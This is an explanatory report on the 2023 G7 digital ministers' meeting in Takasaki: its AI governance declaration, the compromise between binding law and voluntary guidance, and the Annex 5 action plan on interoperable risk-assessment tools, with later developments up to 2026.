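# The G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, April 2023

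## What the meeting was and who took part

The 2023 G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting took place in Takasaki, Gunma Prefecture, Japan, on 29 and 30 April. Ministers and senior officials from the Group of Seven, an informal forum of wealthy democracies, adopted a declaration of 59 paragraphs with five annexes. Most of the text concerns data, networks, the internet, new technologies and competition. Ten paragraphs and one annex concern artificial intelligence. They set out a common position on how governments should make rules for AI, an action plan on "tools for trustworthy AI" (regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks, technical standards and assurance techniques), and a plan for talks on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or code).

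On 20 May, three weeks later, the G7's heads of government met in Hiroshima and instructed their ministers to open talks on generative AI, called the Hiroshima AI Process. Despite the close timing, it is hard to tell how much of what followed came from Takasaki, because such meetings cannot make law and several other bodies were working on the same problems that spring.

### The G7 and its ministerial meetings

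The G7's members are Japan, the United States, Canada and four European countries: Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The European Union also takes part in the meetings but never holds the presidency. The first summit took place near Paris in November 1975, after the first oil crisis, and the leaders at first discussed mostly economic matters. The group has no charter or secretariat, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *What Does the G7 Do?*, so much depends on the member that holds the presidency for the calendar year. That member sets the agenda, hosts the summit and, according to *About G7*, decides which ministers meet and on what subjects. Japan held the presidency in 2023 for the seventh time, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The G7*.

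The leaders' personal representatives, called "sherpas", do most of the preparation for a summit, while ministers work out policy in their own fields. Japan held fourteen sets of ministerial meetings around the country in 2023, from foreign affairs in Karuizawa to health in Nagasaki. *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, maps them all. Ten of the groups, including the digital ministers, met before the leaders did.

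A ministerial declaration is a political commitment that governments can ignore without breaking any law. Ministers usually adopt it by consensus, so a delegation that dislikes a sentence can hold out for a weaker one. Even the communiqué issued by G7 leaders, who rank above ministers, is non-binding, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. In paragraph 56 of the Takasaki declaration (G7, 2023), the ministers only "encourage the G7 Leaders to take note of our discussions".

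Governments may still keep promises that nobody can enforce. The political scientist John Kirton's G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores members on whether they keep their leaders' promises. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) reports average compliance of 92% with AI commitments since 2018, compared with 78% for all subjects. The 92% figure is based on only four of more than a hundred commitments, all four made by leaders, so it is weak evidence about compliance with a text that ministers signed.

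### The chairs and the delegations

The delegates met at G Messe Gunma, the prefecture's convention centre, according to *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* from Japan's Digital Agency. Three Japanese ministries, each with its own interest in the subject, jointly hosted the meeting, and their ministers co-chaired it.

Takeaki Matsumoto, minister for internal affairs and communications, headed the ministry with the longest record on AI principles. It had raised the subject in the G7 in 2016, drafted guidelines for AI developers in 2017 and issued guidelines for AI use in 2019. Yasutoshi Nishimura, minister of economy, trade and industry, represented the ministry that deals with companies. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, 上河辺's survey of AI rule-making for the Japanese institute JIPDEC, describes how the two ministries divided the work. The communications ministry wrote its 2019 guidelines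 as a commentary for service providers and business users, while the industry ministry's 2021 guidelines address firms that develop and operate AI systems or supply the data. Taro Kono, minister for digital transformation, ran the Digital Agency, whose main interest at the meeting was the movement of data across borders.

Nishimura's ministry, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, also promoted "agile governance", an approach to regulation that sets goals and revises guidance often instead of fixing detailed rules in advance. On 28 April the ministry and the World Economic Forum held a Digital Transformation Summit in nearby Shibukawa, where a task force of experts and industry representatives from G7 countries recommended this approach. Parliamentary business kept Kono away from one session, and a robot modelled on him spoke in his place about fax machines, floppy disks and data flows.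 Nishimura brought the task force's recommendations to the ministers' meeting the next day. The ministry reported in *"G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma" Held* (2023) that participants agreed with the principles of agile governance. The declaration's wording is weaker, as the ministers "acknowledge the need" for agile governance and for "a possible common approach" (paragraph 34).

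The chairs held bilateral talks alongside the meeting. The industry ministry's list of these talks and the list in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gumma* (2023), from Japan's Digital Agency, together identify the senior delegate from each of the other members.

| Member | Delegate | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Francis Bilodeau | Associate Deputy Minister of Innovation, Science and Economic Development |
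| France | Jean-Noël Barrot | Minister for Digital Transition and Telecommunications |
| Germany | Volker Wissing | Federal Minister for Digital and Transport |
| Italy | Valentino Valentini | Vice Minister of Enterprises and Made in Italy |
| United Kingdom | Paul Scully | Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for tech and the digital economy |
| United States | Nathaniel Fick | Ambassador at Large for Cyberspace and Digital Policy |
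| European Union | Margrethe Vestager | Executive Vice-President of the European Commission |

"Ministers' meeting" is thus a loose description. Washington sent an ambassador and Ottawa a senior official, while London and Rome sent junior ministers.

Japan also invited India, Indonesia and Ukraine. India held the presidency of the larger G20 that year, and its minister for electronics, communications and railways, Ashwini Vaishnaw, attended in person. In *April 30th Press Conference*, Kono thanked the Ukrainian deputy minister Ionan for travelling in wartime and named Indonesia's delegate as Tayyiba, secretary-general of the communications ministry. Five international organisations sent representatives: the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union, the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development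 (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that researches policy and sets non-binding standards. The list of participants does not include the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), although the OECD housed its secretariat and the ministers proposed to give it practical projects on generative AI.

### Earlier G7 work on AI

Paragraph 39 of the declaration begins, "In 2016, we initiated an international discussion on AI principles." This refers to a meeting of G7 information and communications ministers in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2016, exactly seven years before the Takasaki meeting. It was the first such meeting in 21 years. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, handed out eight draft principles for AI research and development and proposed that the G7 lead international work on them. They included human control over AI networks and respect for human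 dignity and privacy.

Records differ on how far the other participants supported Takaichi's proposal. In the presentation *Towards AI Network Society*, Tsuchiya (2018), an official of the communications ministry, says the participating countries agreed to it. The Japan Times (2016) reported, more cautiously, that Takaichi claimed general support for further discussion. The joint declaration of the G7 (2016) mentions AI only in paragraph 27, in a list with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics, with no mention of principles. The transcript of the closing press conference, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), also suggests limited support. Takaichi spoke about AI at some length, offering a personal impression as chair, but none of the British, European, Italian, American and German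 delegates mentioned it in the statements that followed.

But Japan continued to work on AI policy. The ministry set up an expert conference, which produced draft guidelines for AI developers in July 2017. They were intended as non-binding "soft law" that would not overburden developers. The ministry also held a conference on AI policy with the OECD in Paris that October. When G7 ministers met in Turin in September 2017, they credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate. So the claim in paragraph 39 has some support from the other members, though not from the 2016 text.

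Kirton, a Canadian, instead begins the story with the 2018 Charlevoix summit, hosted by Canada, where G7 leaders made 24 commitments on AI, their first on the subject. By Kirton's count, leaders made only two more from 2019 to 2022. Paragraph 39 does not mention Charlevoix. The two accounts are compatible, since paragraph 39 concerns ministers and Kirton's concerns leaders, but each begins in the teller's own country.

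The lasting work took place in other forums. In May 2019 OECD countries adopted a recommendation on trustworthy AI, the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for handling AI responsibly and five recommendations on national policy and international cooperation. A month later the G20 drew its own AI principles from it, which brought in countries well beyond the G7. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) followed on 15 June 2020. Its founding statement lists fourteen countries and the European Union, including every G7 member, and takes its values from the OECD text. In paragraph 39 of their declaration, the ministers wrote that their 2016 discussion "helped pave the way" for the OECD principles and that they had "supported" the launch of GPAI. The record supports little more than that. The delegates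 in Takasaki did not need to negotiate principles from scratch, because their governments had all accepted the OECD principles four years earlier.

### April 2023

The technology in public use had changed since 2019. The bank UBS estimated that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. According to Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, this made ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

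On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were among the 27,565 people who had signed by 5 May.

In March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train the system and did not check users' ages. Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a notice of 12 April, set out the conditions for lifting the order and gave OpenAI until 30 April, the day the Takasaki meeting closed, to meet them. OpenAI met the deadline, and Mukherjee and Vagnoni, in *Italy restores ChatGPT after OpenAI responds to regulator*,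 reported on 28 April that the service was back with an age check, a clearer privacy policy and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training. The Garante kept its investigation open, and Europe's privacy regulators had by then set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

On 27 April, the political groups in the European Parliament agreed on a position on the AI Act, the EU's draft law on artificial intelligence. Reuters' *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI* (2023) reported a new requirement that companies deploying generative AI disclose the copyrighted material used to develop their systems. Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position* reported that a committee vote was expected on 11 May and a vote of the full Parliament perhaps in June. Negotiations with the member states would follow. Still, Vestager arrived in Japan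 with a draft law more comprehensive than anything the other delegations had.

The Yomiuri Shimbun's *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023) described a draft of the G7's text on 20 April, nine days before the meeting. The draft already included the action plan on AI, the commitment to human-centred and trustworthy uses, the request for OECD analysis, the new framework for data transfers and the autumn meeting on competition. The article mentioned ChatGPT as the sort of technology at issue but reported no plan for separate talks on generative AI. That plan appears in paragraph 47 of the final declaration. The article may have left the plan out, so its absence there does not prove that ministers or their officials added it in the last days.

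### The agenda and the text

The declaration follows the six items of the agenda, with eight opening paragraphs and five closing ones around them.

| Agenda item | Paragraphs | Annexes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border data flows and Data Free Flow with Trust | 9–13 | 1: vision and priorities for putting the idea into operation |
| Secure and resilient digital infrastructure | 14–21 | 2: vision for networks beyond 5G; 3: action plan on infrastructure |
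| Internet governance | 22–29 | 4: action plan for an open and secure internet |
| Emerging and disruptive technologies | 30–38 | none |
| Responsible AI and global AI governance | 39–48 | 5: action plan on tools for trustworthy AI |
| Digital competition | 49–54 | none |

The AI section of the ministers' declaration has ten paragraphs, more than any other section and about a sixth of the total. One paragraph covers generative AI, and the other nine cover history, principles, standards and the endorsement of Annex 5.

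Data flows have half as many paragraphs, but they dominated Kono's account of the meeting, and the achievement he wanted to announce was a new international body. In the press conference on 30 April, he reached generative AI only near the end and treated it mainly as another reason to care about data, since misinformation in the data could lead an AI system to produce fake news and careless handling could expose personal information. The Digital Agency's notes record that he also discussed generative AI in private with the Canadian, Italian and American delegates.

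Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT) is Japan's proposal that data should cross borders freely under safeguards for privacy, security and intellectual property. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe put it forward at Davos in 2019, and the G20 endorsed it in Osaka that year. The G7 added a roadmap under Britain's presidency in 2021 and an action plan under Germany's in 2022. In Takasaki the ministers agreed to create an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, in which governments, businesses and experts would work together on the obstacles to cross-border data flows. The Digital Agency announced that the new body would have a permanent secretariat. Kono wanted it running within a year, and Japan had two projects ready to propose, an international database of data regulations and a regulatory "sandbox" for trying out privacy technology. The G7 leaders approved the body in Hiroshima on 20 May. The digital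 ministers met again by video on 1 December 2023 and adopted a separate statement on putting DFFT into operation, according to *G7 Digital & Tech Ministers' Meeting Held* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Kono chaired the part of that meeting on DFFT, and the other part dealt with the Hiroshima AI Process.

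## What the ministers agreed about AI rules

The ministers came to Takasaki with different views on whether AI needed a binding law. They agreed on common goals and let each government decide how to meet them.

### The positions before the talks

Nishimura said on 28 April, the day before the meeting, that Japan hoped for agreement on "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation", according to a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal. A week earlier, he had told journalists that he wanted rules that draw on private-sector knowledge and leave room for innovation, rather than uniform controls imposed in advance, according to his ministry's transcript, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (METI, 2023).

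Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explained Japan's reasoning before the meeting in *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation*. Japan's industry ministry had concluded in 2021 that binding requirements for all AI systems were unnecessary for the time being. It argued that lawmakers cannot keep pace with the technology and that detailed, fixed rules could stifle innovation. Companies in Japan were still subject to other laws. For example, large online malls and app stores had to disclose the main factors behind their search rankings, and high-speed algorithmic traders had to register with the government. Habuka also described AI projects that companies abandoned after public criticism, mostly over privacy, even though the companies had not necessarily broken any law.

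But he acknowledged that although someone harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence, it is hard to establish who was negligent when the system's output is unpredictable and its causes are unclear. Japan's product liability law eases the burden of proof only for physical goods, so it does not cover the AI program itself.

That weakness is a good argument for a binding law. Requiring companies to meet certain duties before they sell a system protects people who could never prove afterwards what had gone wrong. Vestager was defending such a law, the EU's AI Act. She told Reuters in Takasaki that the EU would probably reach political agreement on it within the year, and she suggested requiring labels on AI-generated images. She saw no reason to wait until the law had passed to discuss changes. Barrot, whose country the Act would bind, rejected a pause in AI development. He wanted innovation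 to continue "within certain guardrails that democracies have to set", and said France would provide some exceptions for small developers.

Habuka grouped Canada with the EU countries because its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required risk management and disclosure for "high-impact" systems. Britain, like Japan, preferred non-binding guidance for each sector. He grouped the United States with Britain and Japan for the moment, but thought it might move closer to the EU if Congress passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill.

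The two groups differed more on legal force than on content. Both took their goals from the OECD AI Principles. Both recommended or required impact assessments, record-keeping and information for the people affected, at least for some high-risk systems.

### The compromise

The drafts that the Yomiuri Shimbun obtained in mid-April went further than the final text and included a policy of aiming for consistent AI rules across the G7. Negotiators also considered a phrase about evaluating AI models under common standards, but dropped it. Europe strongly resisted the policy on consistent rules, according to unnamed sources in the newspaper's account, which Asia News Network (2023) republished. The EU wanted to treat talks between governments on AI rules as a "long-term goal". At Japan's initiative, the ministers settled on "interoperability" between national frameworks.

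The EU opposed common rules even though it had the strictest draft law of any member. The Yomiuri inferred that the Europeans probably feared Japan and the United States would weaken any common rule, which the EU would then have to accept. This motive makes sense because the G7 decides by consensus.

Four paragraphs of the declaration contain most of the compromise, and each has something for both camps.

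| Paragraph | What the ministers agreed | Useful to supporters of a binding law | Useful to supporters of flexible guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | To promote human-centric, trustworthy AI and oppose its misuse against democratic values, free expression and human rights | Puts rights at the centre of AI policy | Relies on the OECD AI Principles, which are not binding |
| 43 | That approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members" | The EU can pass its law | Japan does not need one |
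| 45 | That AI policies and regulations should be risk-based and forward-looking | Names fundamental freedoms, privacy and personal data | Asks for "an open and enabling environment" for AI development |
| 46 | That policies and regulations should fit the context in which people use AI | The AI Act sorts systems by their use | Mentions sectoral, institutional and cultural differences |

In paragraph 43, the G7 members share a "common vision and goal", and only their approaches and instruments differ. *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, Habuka's CSIS commentary after the summit, shortens the quotation so that the goal itself seems to vary between members. His conclusion that the ministers did not try to harmonise their rules still holds.

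Paragraph 45 contains the most specific advice to lawmakers, but the ministers presented it as a position they already held, using "reaffirm" in its first sentence and "reassert" in its second.

Both camps appeared satisfied in public. Vestager said the conclusions showed that "we are definitely not alone in this". Matsumoto told reporters that the ministers saw a need to encourage the development and use of AI and to have appropriate rules, according to *G-7 digital ministers pledge to promote safe, 'responsible AI'*, a Yomiuri report in The Spokesman-Review.

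### What "risk-based" means

All the members could accept the term "risk-based" partly because they used it differently. Habuka's CSIS commentary compares the EU's AI Act with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute. Under the Act, legislators sort AI systems into four classes (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk) according to their purpose and users. Social scoring by governments is unacceptable, for instance, and AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk if a failure could endanger life and health. Under the American framework, each organisation assesses its own systems. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the seriousness of its consequences. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, and where no law or industry guideline does, it leaves organisations to define a reasonable tolerance.

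Habuka concludes that the shared meaning of "risk-based" may be little more than the principle that regulation should be necessary and proportionate. The concepts of risk are closer than his comparison suggests, since the final AI Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The main difference is who judges the risk. EU legislators judge it in advance for a whole class of uses, while in the United States each organisation judges it for its own system.

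A tool that reads job applications, scores each applicant and shows a recruiter the best twenty is high-risk under the AI Act because of its purpose, however accurate it is. Annex III, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The tool is high-risk even if the recruiter can overrule the ranking, because the scores are still a primary input to the decision, according to the European Commission's guidance on such tools, *Employment*. The supplier therefore has to meet the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, documentation and human oversight. Software that only schedules interviews or files CVs in a searchable database is exempt, because it has no material influence on who gets the job.

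An American employer following the NIST framework would start by estimating the likely harm. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in fifty. A small firm with 100 qualified applicants a year would turn away two of them, and a national retailer with 50,000 would turn away 1,000. The two employers could reasonably reach different decisions about the same software. NIST also advises comparing a system with the human work it replaces, so each employer would need to know how often its own recruiters make the same mistake. An employer that found the risk unacceptable should stop using the tool until it could manage that risk. But the framework is voluntary, and an employer that ignored this advice would face a penalty only if its use of the tool broke a law, such as a ban on discrimination.

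Japan's approach resembles the American one. The *AI Guidelines for Business*, issued jointly by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the industry ministry, asks companies to estimate the impact and probability of hazards beforehand and match their precautions to the result. Companies also decide for themselves which matters need the most effort.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo have developed a method for such assessments, the Risk Chain Model, and their first case study is a recruitment tool. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Risk Assessment & Control Coordination for AI services* (2022) sets out five steps, in which the company defines the service's values and objectives, identifies the most serious risk scenarios, traces the chain of factors behind each, chooses controls along the chain, and divides the work among those involved. According to the institute's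 *Risk Chain Model (RCModel) Guide Ver 1.0* (2021), the controls can apply to the AI system, the service provider or the user. If the screening tool had learned from past hiring decisions to rank women lower, for example, the developer could correct the training data, the provider could monitor the results, and the recruiter could read a sample of the rejected applications. No Japanese law requires a company to use this method.

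All three ways of handling the tool satisfy paragraph 45. The declaration doesn't specify which assessment a supplier selling the tool in all three markets should carry out, or whether a regulator in one country would accept an assessment made for another. The ministers left these questions to their action plan.

### Two misreadings in the press

Reuters reported that the ministers had agreed on risk-based "regulation", and the word appeared in headlines such as The Jakarta Post's *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023). In the declaration, the ministers used the phrase "AI policies and regulations" and counted "non-regulatory frameworks" among the tools for trustworthy AI. A government can therefore fully meet the commitment by publishing only guidance. Reuters quoted the "may vary" clause later in its report, but readers of the headline could easily conclude that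 Japan and the United States had accepted the European view of legislation.

In the other misreading, which favoured Japan, the Yomiuri reported that the ministers had agreed on five principles for using AI and other new technologies: the rule of law, due process, democracy, respect for human rights and making use of opportunities for innovation. *G7 agree to pursue ‘responsible AI’ amid rapid spread of ChatGPT use*, a story by the Japanese news agency Kyodo in the South China Morning Post, also reported five principles. The list comes from paragraph 34, in the section on emerging technologies in general, where the ministers did not number the items. They named four principles and added that governance should pursue them "while harnessing the opportunities of innovation".

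The number five may have come from the hosts, as Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry called the list the "five principles of agile governance" in its summary of the meeting. Paragraph 34 covers AI because AI is an emerging technology, but the declaration's section on AI does not contain the word "agile", so Nishimura did not get the agreement on agile governance of AI that he had hoped for.

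### What the text leaves out

The AI paragraphs place no duties on the companies that develop AI. The closest statement is in paragraph 4, where the ministers "underscore the need for technology companies to behave responsibly". The AI paragraphs also set no threshold for high-risk systems and no deadlines for AI rules, although the ministers did schedule a summit on digital competition for autumn 2023.

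The ministers also did not mention the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI systems, one of the fears behind the open letter that had called for a pause five weeks earlier. In his CSIS commentary, Habuka similarly criticises the G7 for worrying more about harmful content than about risks inherent in AI, such as unpredictable or unexplainable behaviour.

His criticism fits the leaders' communiqué better than the ministers' declaration. He draws on both texts, but his examples of online harassment and threats to children come from the communiqué. The ministers did mention disinformation, but paragraph 42 of their declaration is about the misuse of AI, which includes more than producing harmful content. A government might use AI to censor its critics, for example. The declaration also refers indirectly to AI's inherent risks, because the ministers based their commitment on the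 OECD AI Principles, which cover explainability, robustness and safety. He is still right about the emphasis, since the ministers described misuse in some detail but hardly discussed how an AI system might fail when everyone involved means well.

There is a reasonable case for such a minimal text. Habuka had argued before the meeting that it was too early to discuss the details of interoperability, because the members had not yet adopted their AI laws. The EU's draft was still changing. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and the Council and Parliament added one before the Act became law. If the G7 had agreed on detailed definitions in April 2023, some of them would soon have been out of date. A more demanding text might also have failed, because Europe had resisted even the milder idea of consistent rules.

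The drawback is that these commitments require so little that a government can hardly break them. No member had to change a law, bill or guideline to comply, and Habuka himself found it unclear what cooperation the G7 texts would add to existing national policies.

### AI law in late 2026

In December 2023, the EU reached the political agreement that Vestager had predicted, and it published the AI Act in July 2024. Part of the Act already applies, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products will follow in August 2028. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, set these dates partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were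 late.

The European Commission now describes its policy in terms that Nishimura could have used, welcoming "simpler, innovation-friendly rules" in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Critics disagree about how much has changed. Reuters (2026) reported complaints that Europe was giving in to big technology companies. Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she called the changes more cosmetic than real and said that Brussels had only gained time. Her argument is stronger on the substance, at least for recruitment tools, which remain in the high-risk class.

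Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it mainly promotes research and use and sets no penalties. The detailed expectations are still in the voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business*. The ministries issued the first version in April 2024 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL. They revised the guidelines three times in under two years, which matches Nishimura's description of agile governance. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) advises companies to first work out which of the guidelines' categories they belong to, such as developer or provider, and warns that one company may belong to several.

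In the United States, Congress has passed no general law on AI, though some states have passed laws of their own. The NIST framework remains voluntary, and NIST is revising it. Canada was one of the countries that favoured binding law in 2023, but it left that group in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued and the country's AI bill died.

The EU has moved somewhat towards the others because of late standards and worries about competitiveness, not because of anything it agreed in Takasaki. The supplier of the job-screening tool does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements in Europe, and can choose whether to follow the official guidance in Japan and the NIST framework in the United States. Although all three approaches will still be "risk-based", the rules in the three markets will differ sharply from December 2027 unless the EU postpones its rules again.

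## The action plan on tools for trustworthy AI

The ministers left each government free to write its own AI rules, so a company that sells in several G7 countries has to deal with the differences. The supplier of the job-screening tool might assess much the same risks three times and report them in three formats. Interoperable rules would spare it some of that work. Regulators would save on enforcement too, according to the OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*, a 2023 comparison of risk frameworks. In paragraph 43 of the declaration, the ministers gave a further reason for interoperability, which is that common tools make it possible to compare assessments of different AI systems. Annex 5 is their plan for achieving it.

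### Four forms of interoperability

Agreeing on a shared vocabulary requires the least of governments, but even that takes work. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* compares the terms in the American framework with those in Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*. NIST defines explainability (how a system works) and interpretability (what its output means in context), while the Japanese guidelines define neither. In Japan, "accountability" includes legal responsibility for AI, and disclosing information comes under "transparency". The glossary in the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* has similar examples. NIST's "mapping" is called "scoping" in ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management. For both NIST and ISO 31000, a "risk" can also be a good outcome, whereas the EU's AI Act uses the word only for harm.

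A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Each country keeps its own text, and readers can use the table to find the corresponding requirements.

Standards development organisations (SDOs) such as ISO and IEC write common technical standards, so that companies in different countries can work from the same document. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Other standards cover measurement, so that two auditors who test the same screening tool with the same method and data should get similar error rates, even if their governments disagree about what rate is acceptable.

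Mutual recognition of audits would save a company the most, because a regulator in one country would accept an audit or certificate from another and the company would not have to repeat it. But the regulator would have to trust foreign auditors, and the two countries' requirements would have to be close enough for one audit to cover both. The ministers did not promise mutual recognition, and Annex 5 mentions only "potential certification schemes" as a subject for discussion.

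### What a crosswalk does for a company

Suppose the supplier has followed the NIST framework and assessed its screening tool before release. It has estimated how often the tool rejects qualified applicants and checked whether women fare worse than men. It now wants to sell the tool in Japan.

NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares the concepts in the American and Japanese texts. Its row on risk assessment matches three entries in the NIST framework to two passages in the Japanese guidelines, with the comment "No differences noted". The supplier can go straight to those passages and check its existing assessment against them. It may need to add something about Japanese applicants, but it can keep its method and much of its paperwork.

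The same comment appears beside 33 of the 39 topics, but NIST explains in a footnote that it rules out only major conceptual differences. One of the 33 topics is explainability and interpretability, the two terms that the Japanese guidelines do not define.

The OECD's due diligence guidance covers more countries. For the step in which a company identifies and assesses possible harm, it lists these provisions among others:

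| Jurisdiction | Matching provisions | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Articles 9(2) and 55(1) | Binding |
| United States | NIST framework, Govern 1 and 4, Map 1–5 | Voluntary |
| Japan | *AI Guidelines for Business*, Appendices 1.B and 2.A | Voluntary |
| United Kingdom | *Introduction to AI Assurance*, including 5.4 on risk assessment and 5.6 on bias audits | Voluntary |
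| Canada | Code of conduct for advanced generative AI, first safety measure | Voluntary |

For the American framework, the OECD's table and the NIST crosswalk share no entries. The OECD lists parts of "Govern" and "Map", while the crosswalk lists parts of "Manage" and "Measure". The OECD's step is broader because it includes a first search for where risks might lie, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, a company that relied on only one table could miss passages listed in the other.

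The supplier most needs help in Europe, because the requirement is law only there. Its American assessment would be useful evidence of the risk analysis that Article 9 of the AI Act demands. But no European authority has to accept that assessment because an OECD table puts NIST's framework next to the Act, and the OECD warns that the table is "not an equivalency framework". The Act also has requirements with no equivalent in the supplier's home country. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, list registration and conformity assessment before sale among the elements that they found only in the EU's rules. Legal recognition is hardly an issue between the United States and Japan, since both frameworks are voluntary.

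### The five points and what came of them

In Annex 5, the G7 ministers "resolve", "endeavor", "welcome" and "seek", but they set no dates or budget and put no government in charge of anything. This makes it hard to tell whether they kept their promises, and even harder to tell what would have happened without those promises.

The first point, support for interoperable tools, contains no action that can be checked. The ministers endorse the plan in paragraph 48. In paragraph 41 they welcome "existing initiatives" on standards and other tools, which suggests that much of the work had already started.

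The second point covers technical standards. The ministers resolved to raise awareness of the work in standards development organisations, help people take part and encourage them to adopt the results. Paragraph 44 singles out small companies, start-ups, academia and wider society. The focus on these groups is sensible because paragraph 43 leaves the process to the private sector, and a start-up can rarely spare an engineer for years of committee meetings. It is unclear whether the G7 set up any joint training or funding for them.

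ISO and IEC published the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, but the action plan adopted that April can hardly have caused it, since standards take years to write. A related standard on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, had reached its final draft by January 2023, when NIST published a crosswalk to it. The G7 repeated its encouragement in October 2023, in item 10 of the Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct, asking developers of advanced AI to help write and adopt international standards.

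#### The workshop

The plan's third point is its most specific promise. The ministers would "endeavor to promote dialogue" through a G7 workshop or roundtable on risk management, auditing and possible certification. Experts and innovators from the member countries would discuss what stops companies from adopting trustworthy AI, how to support small firms that operate internationally, and what regulation, standards and certification can each contribute.

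It is unclear whether this workshop took place. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks government measures, lists five events in its timeline of the action plan between April and December 2023. These include the leaders' adoption of the plan on 20 May and a leaders' statement on interoperability on 6 December, but no workshop. A meeting of experts is not a policy measure, so the tracker could easily have omitted it. The G7 may also have moved the discussion into the Hiroshima AI Process, which accounted for much of the ministers' AI work from May onwards.

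#### Work with international organisations

The fourth point covers metrics and tools developed with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO. The OECD's part began before the Takasaki meeting. A March 2022 slide presentation (OECD, 2022) lists as a next step a risk assessment framework for "global interoperability" that draws on work in the EU, the United States and ISO.

The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* (2023) reduced several frameworks to four common steps. A company defines the scope and criteria of its assessment, assesses the risks, treats them, and governs the whole process. An OECD expert group then planned to map existing standards and guidelines onto these steps. The *Common guideposts* paper presents the result of that mapping and finds that all the frameworks it covers follow a similar, "sometimes functionally equivalent" process, although some elements differ.

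The OECD had already begun mapping the frameworks. In paragraph 43 the ministers "commend work to date" on this and say that they intend to support it. It is unclear what that support consisted of. The OECD later applied the same idea in its due diligence guidance, whose tables cover about twenty frameworks, including ones from Singapore, South Korea and Australia.

GPAI's experts also took up the subject, though late. The ITU Association of Japan (2025) reported that a group at GPAI's Tokyo centre had proposed a "dynamic mapping" of AI governance frameworks. The group observed that many maps already existed but practitioners still had difficulties. Crosswalks in general are open to such difficulties, because each new version of a framework can make the old tables out of date.

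Habuka's 2023 commentary mentions projects to put UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics into practice. These were under way before the plan, and it is unclear what, if anything, UNESCO did because of the plan.

#### The Japanese and American crosswalks

The two crosswalks between Japan and the United States are the closest thing to a practical result. Two G7 members made them, and they serve the aim stated in the title of Annex 5. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Japan's AI Safety Institute as the provider of both, and dates the crosswalk on terms to April 2024 and the one on concepts to September 2024. The Japanese ministries had published their guidelines only in April 2024, so the work started promptly.

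The same list is the best evidence against giving the plan much credit. NIST published a comparison of its framework with the OECD's recommendation and the EU's draft AI Act in January 2023, three months before Takasaki. The software industry group BSA followed with its own on 12 April. Singapore, which is not in the G7, had a crosswalk with NIST by October 2023, before Japan did, and South Korea had one by the end of 2024. Countries evidently made crosswalks with NIST whether or not they had signed Annex 5. Neither of the Japanese documents mentions the G7 plan, though it may have encouraged the officials who wrote them.

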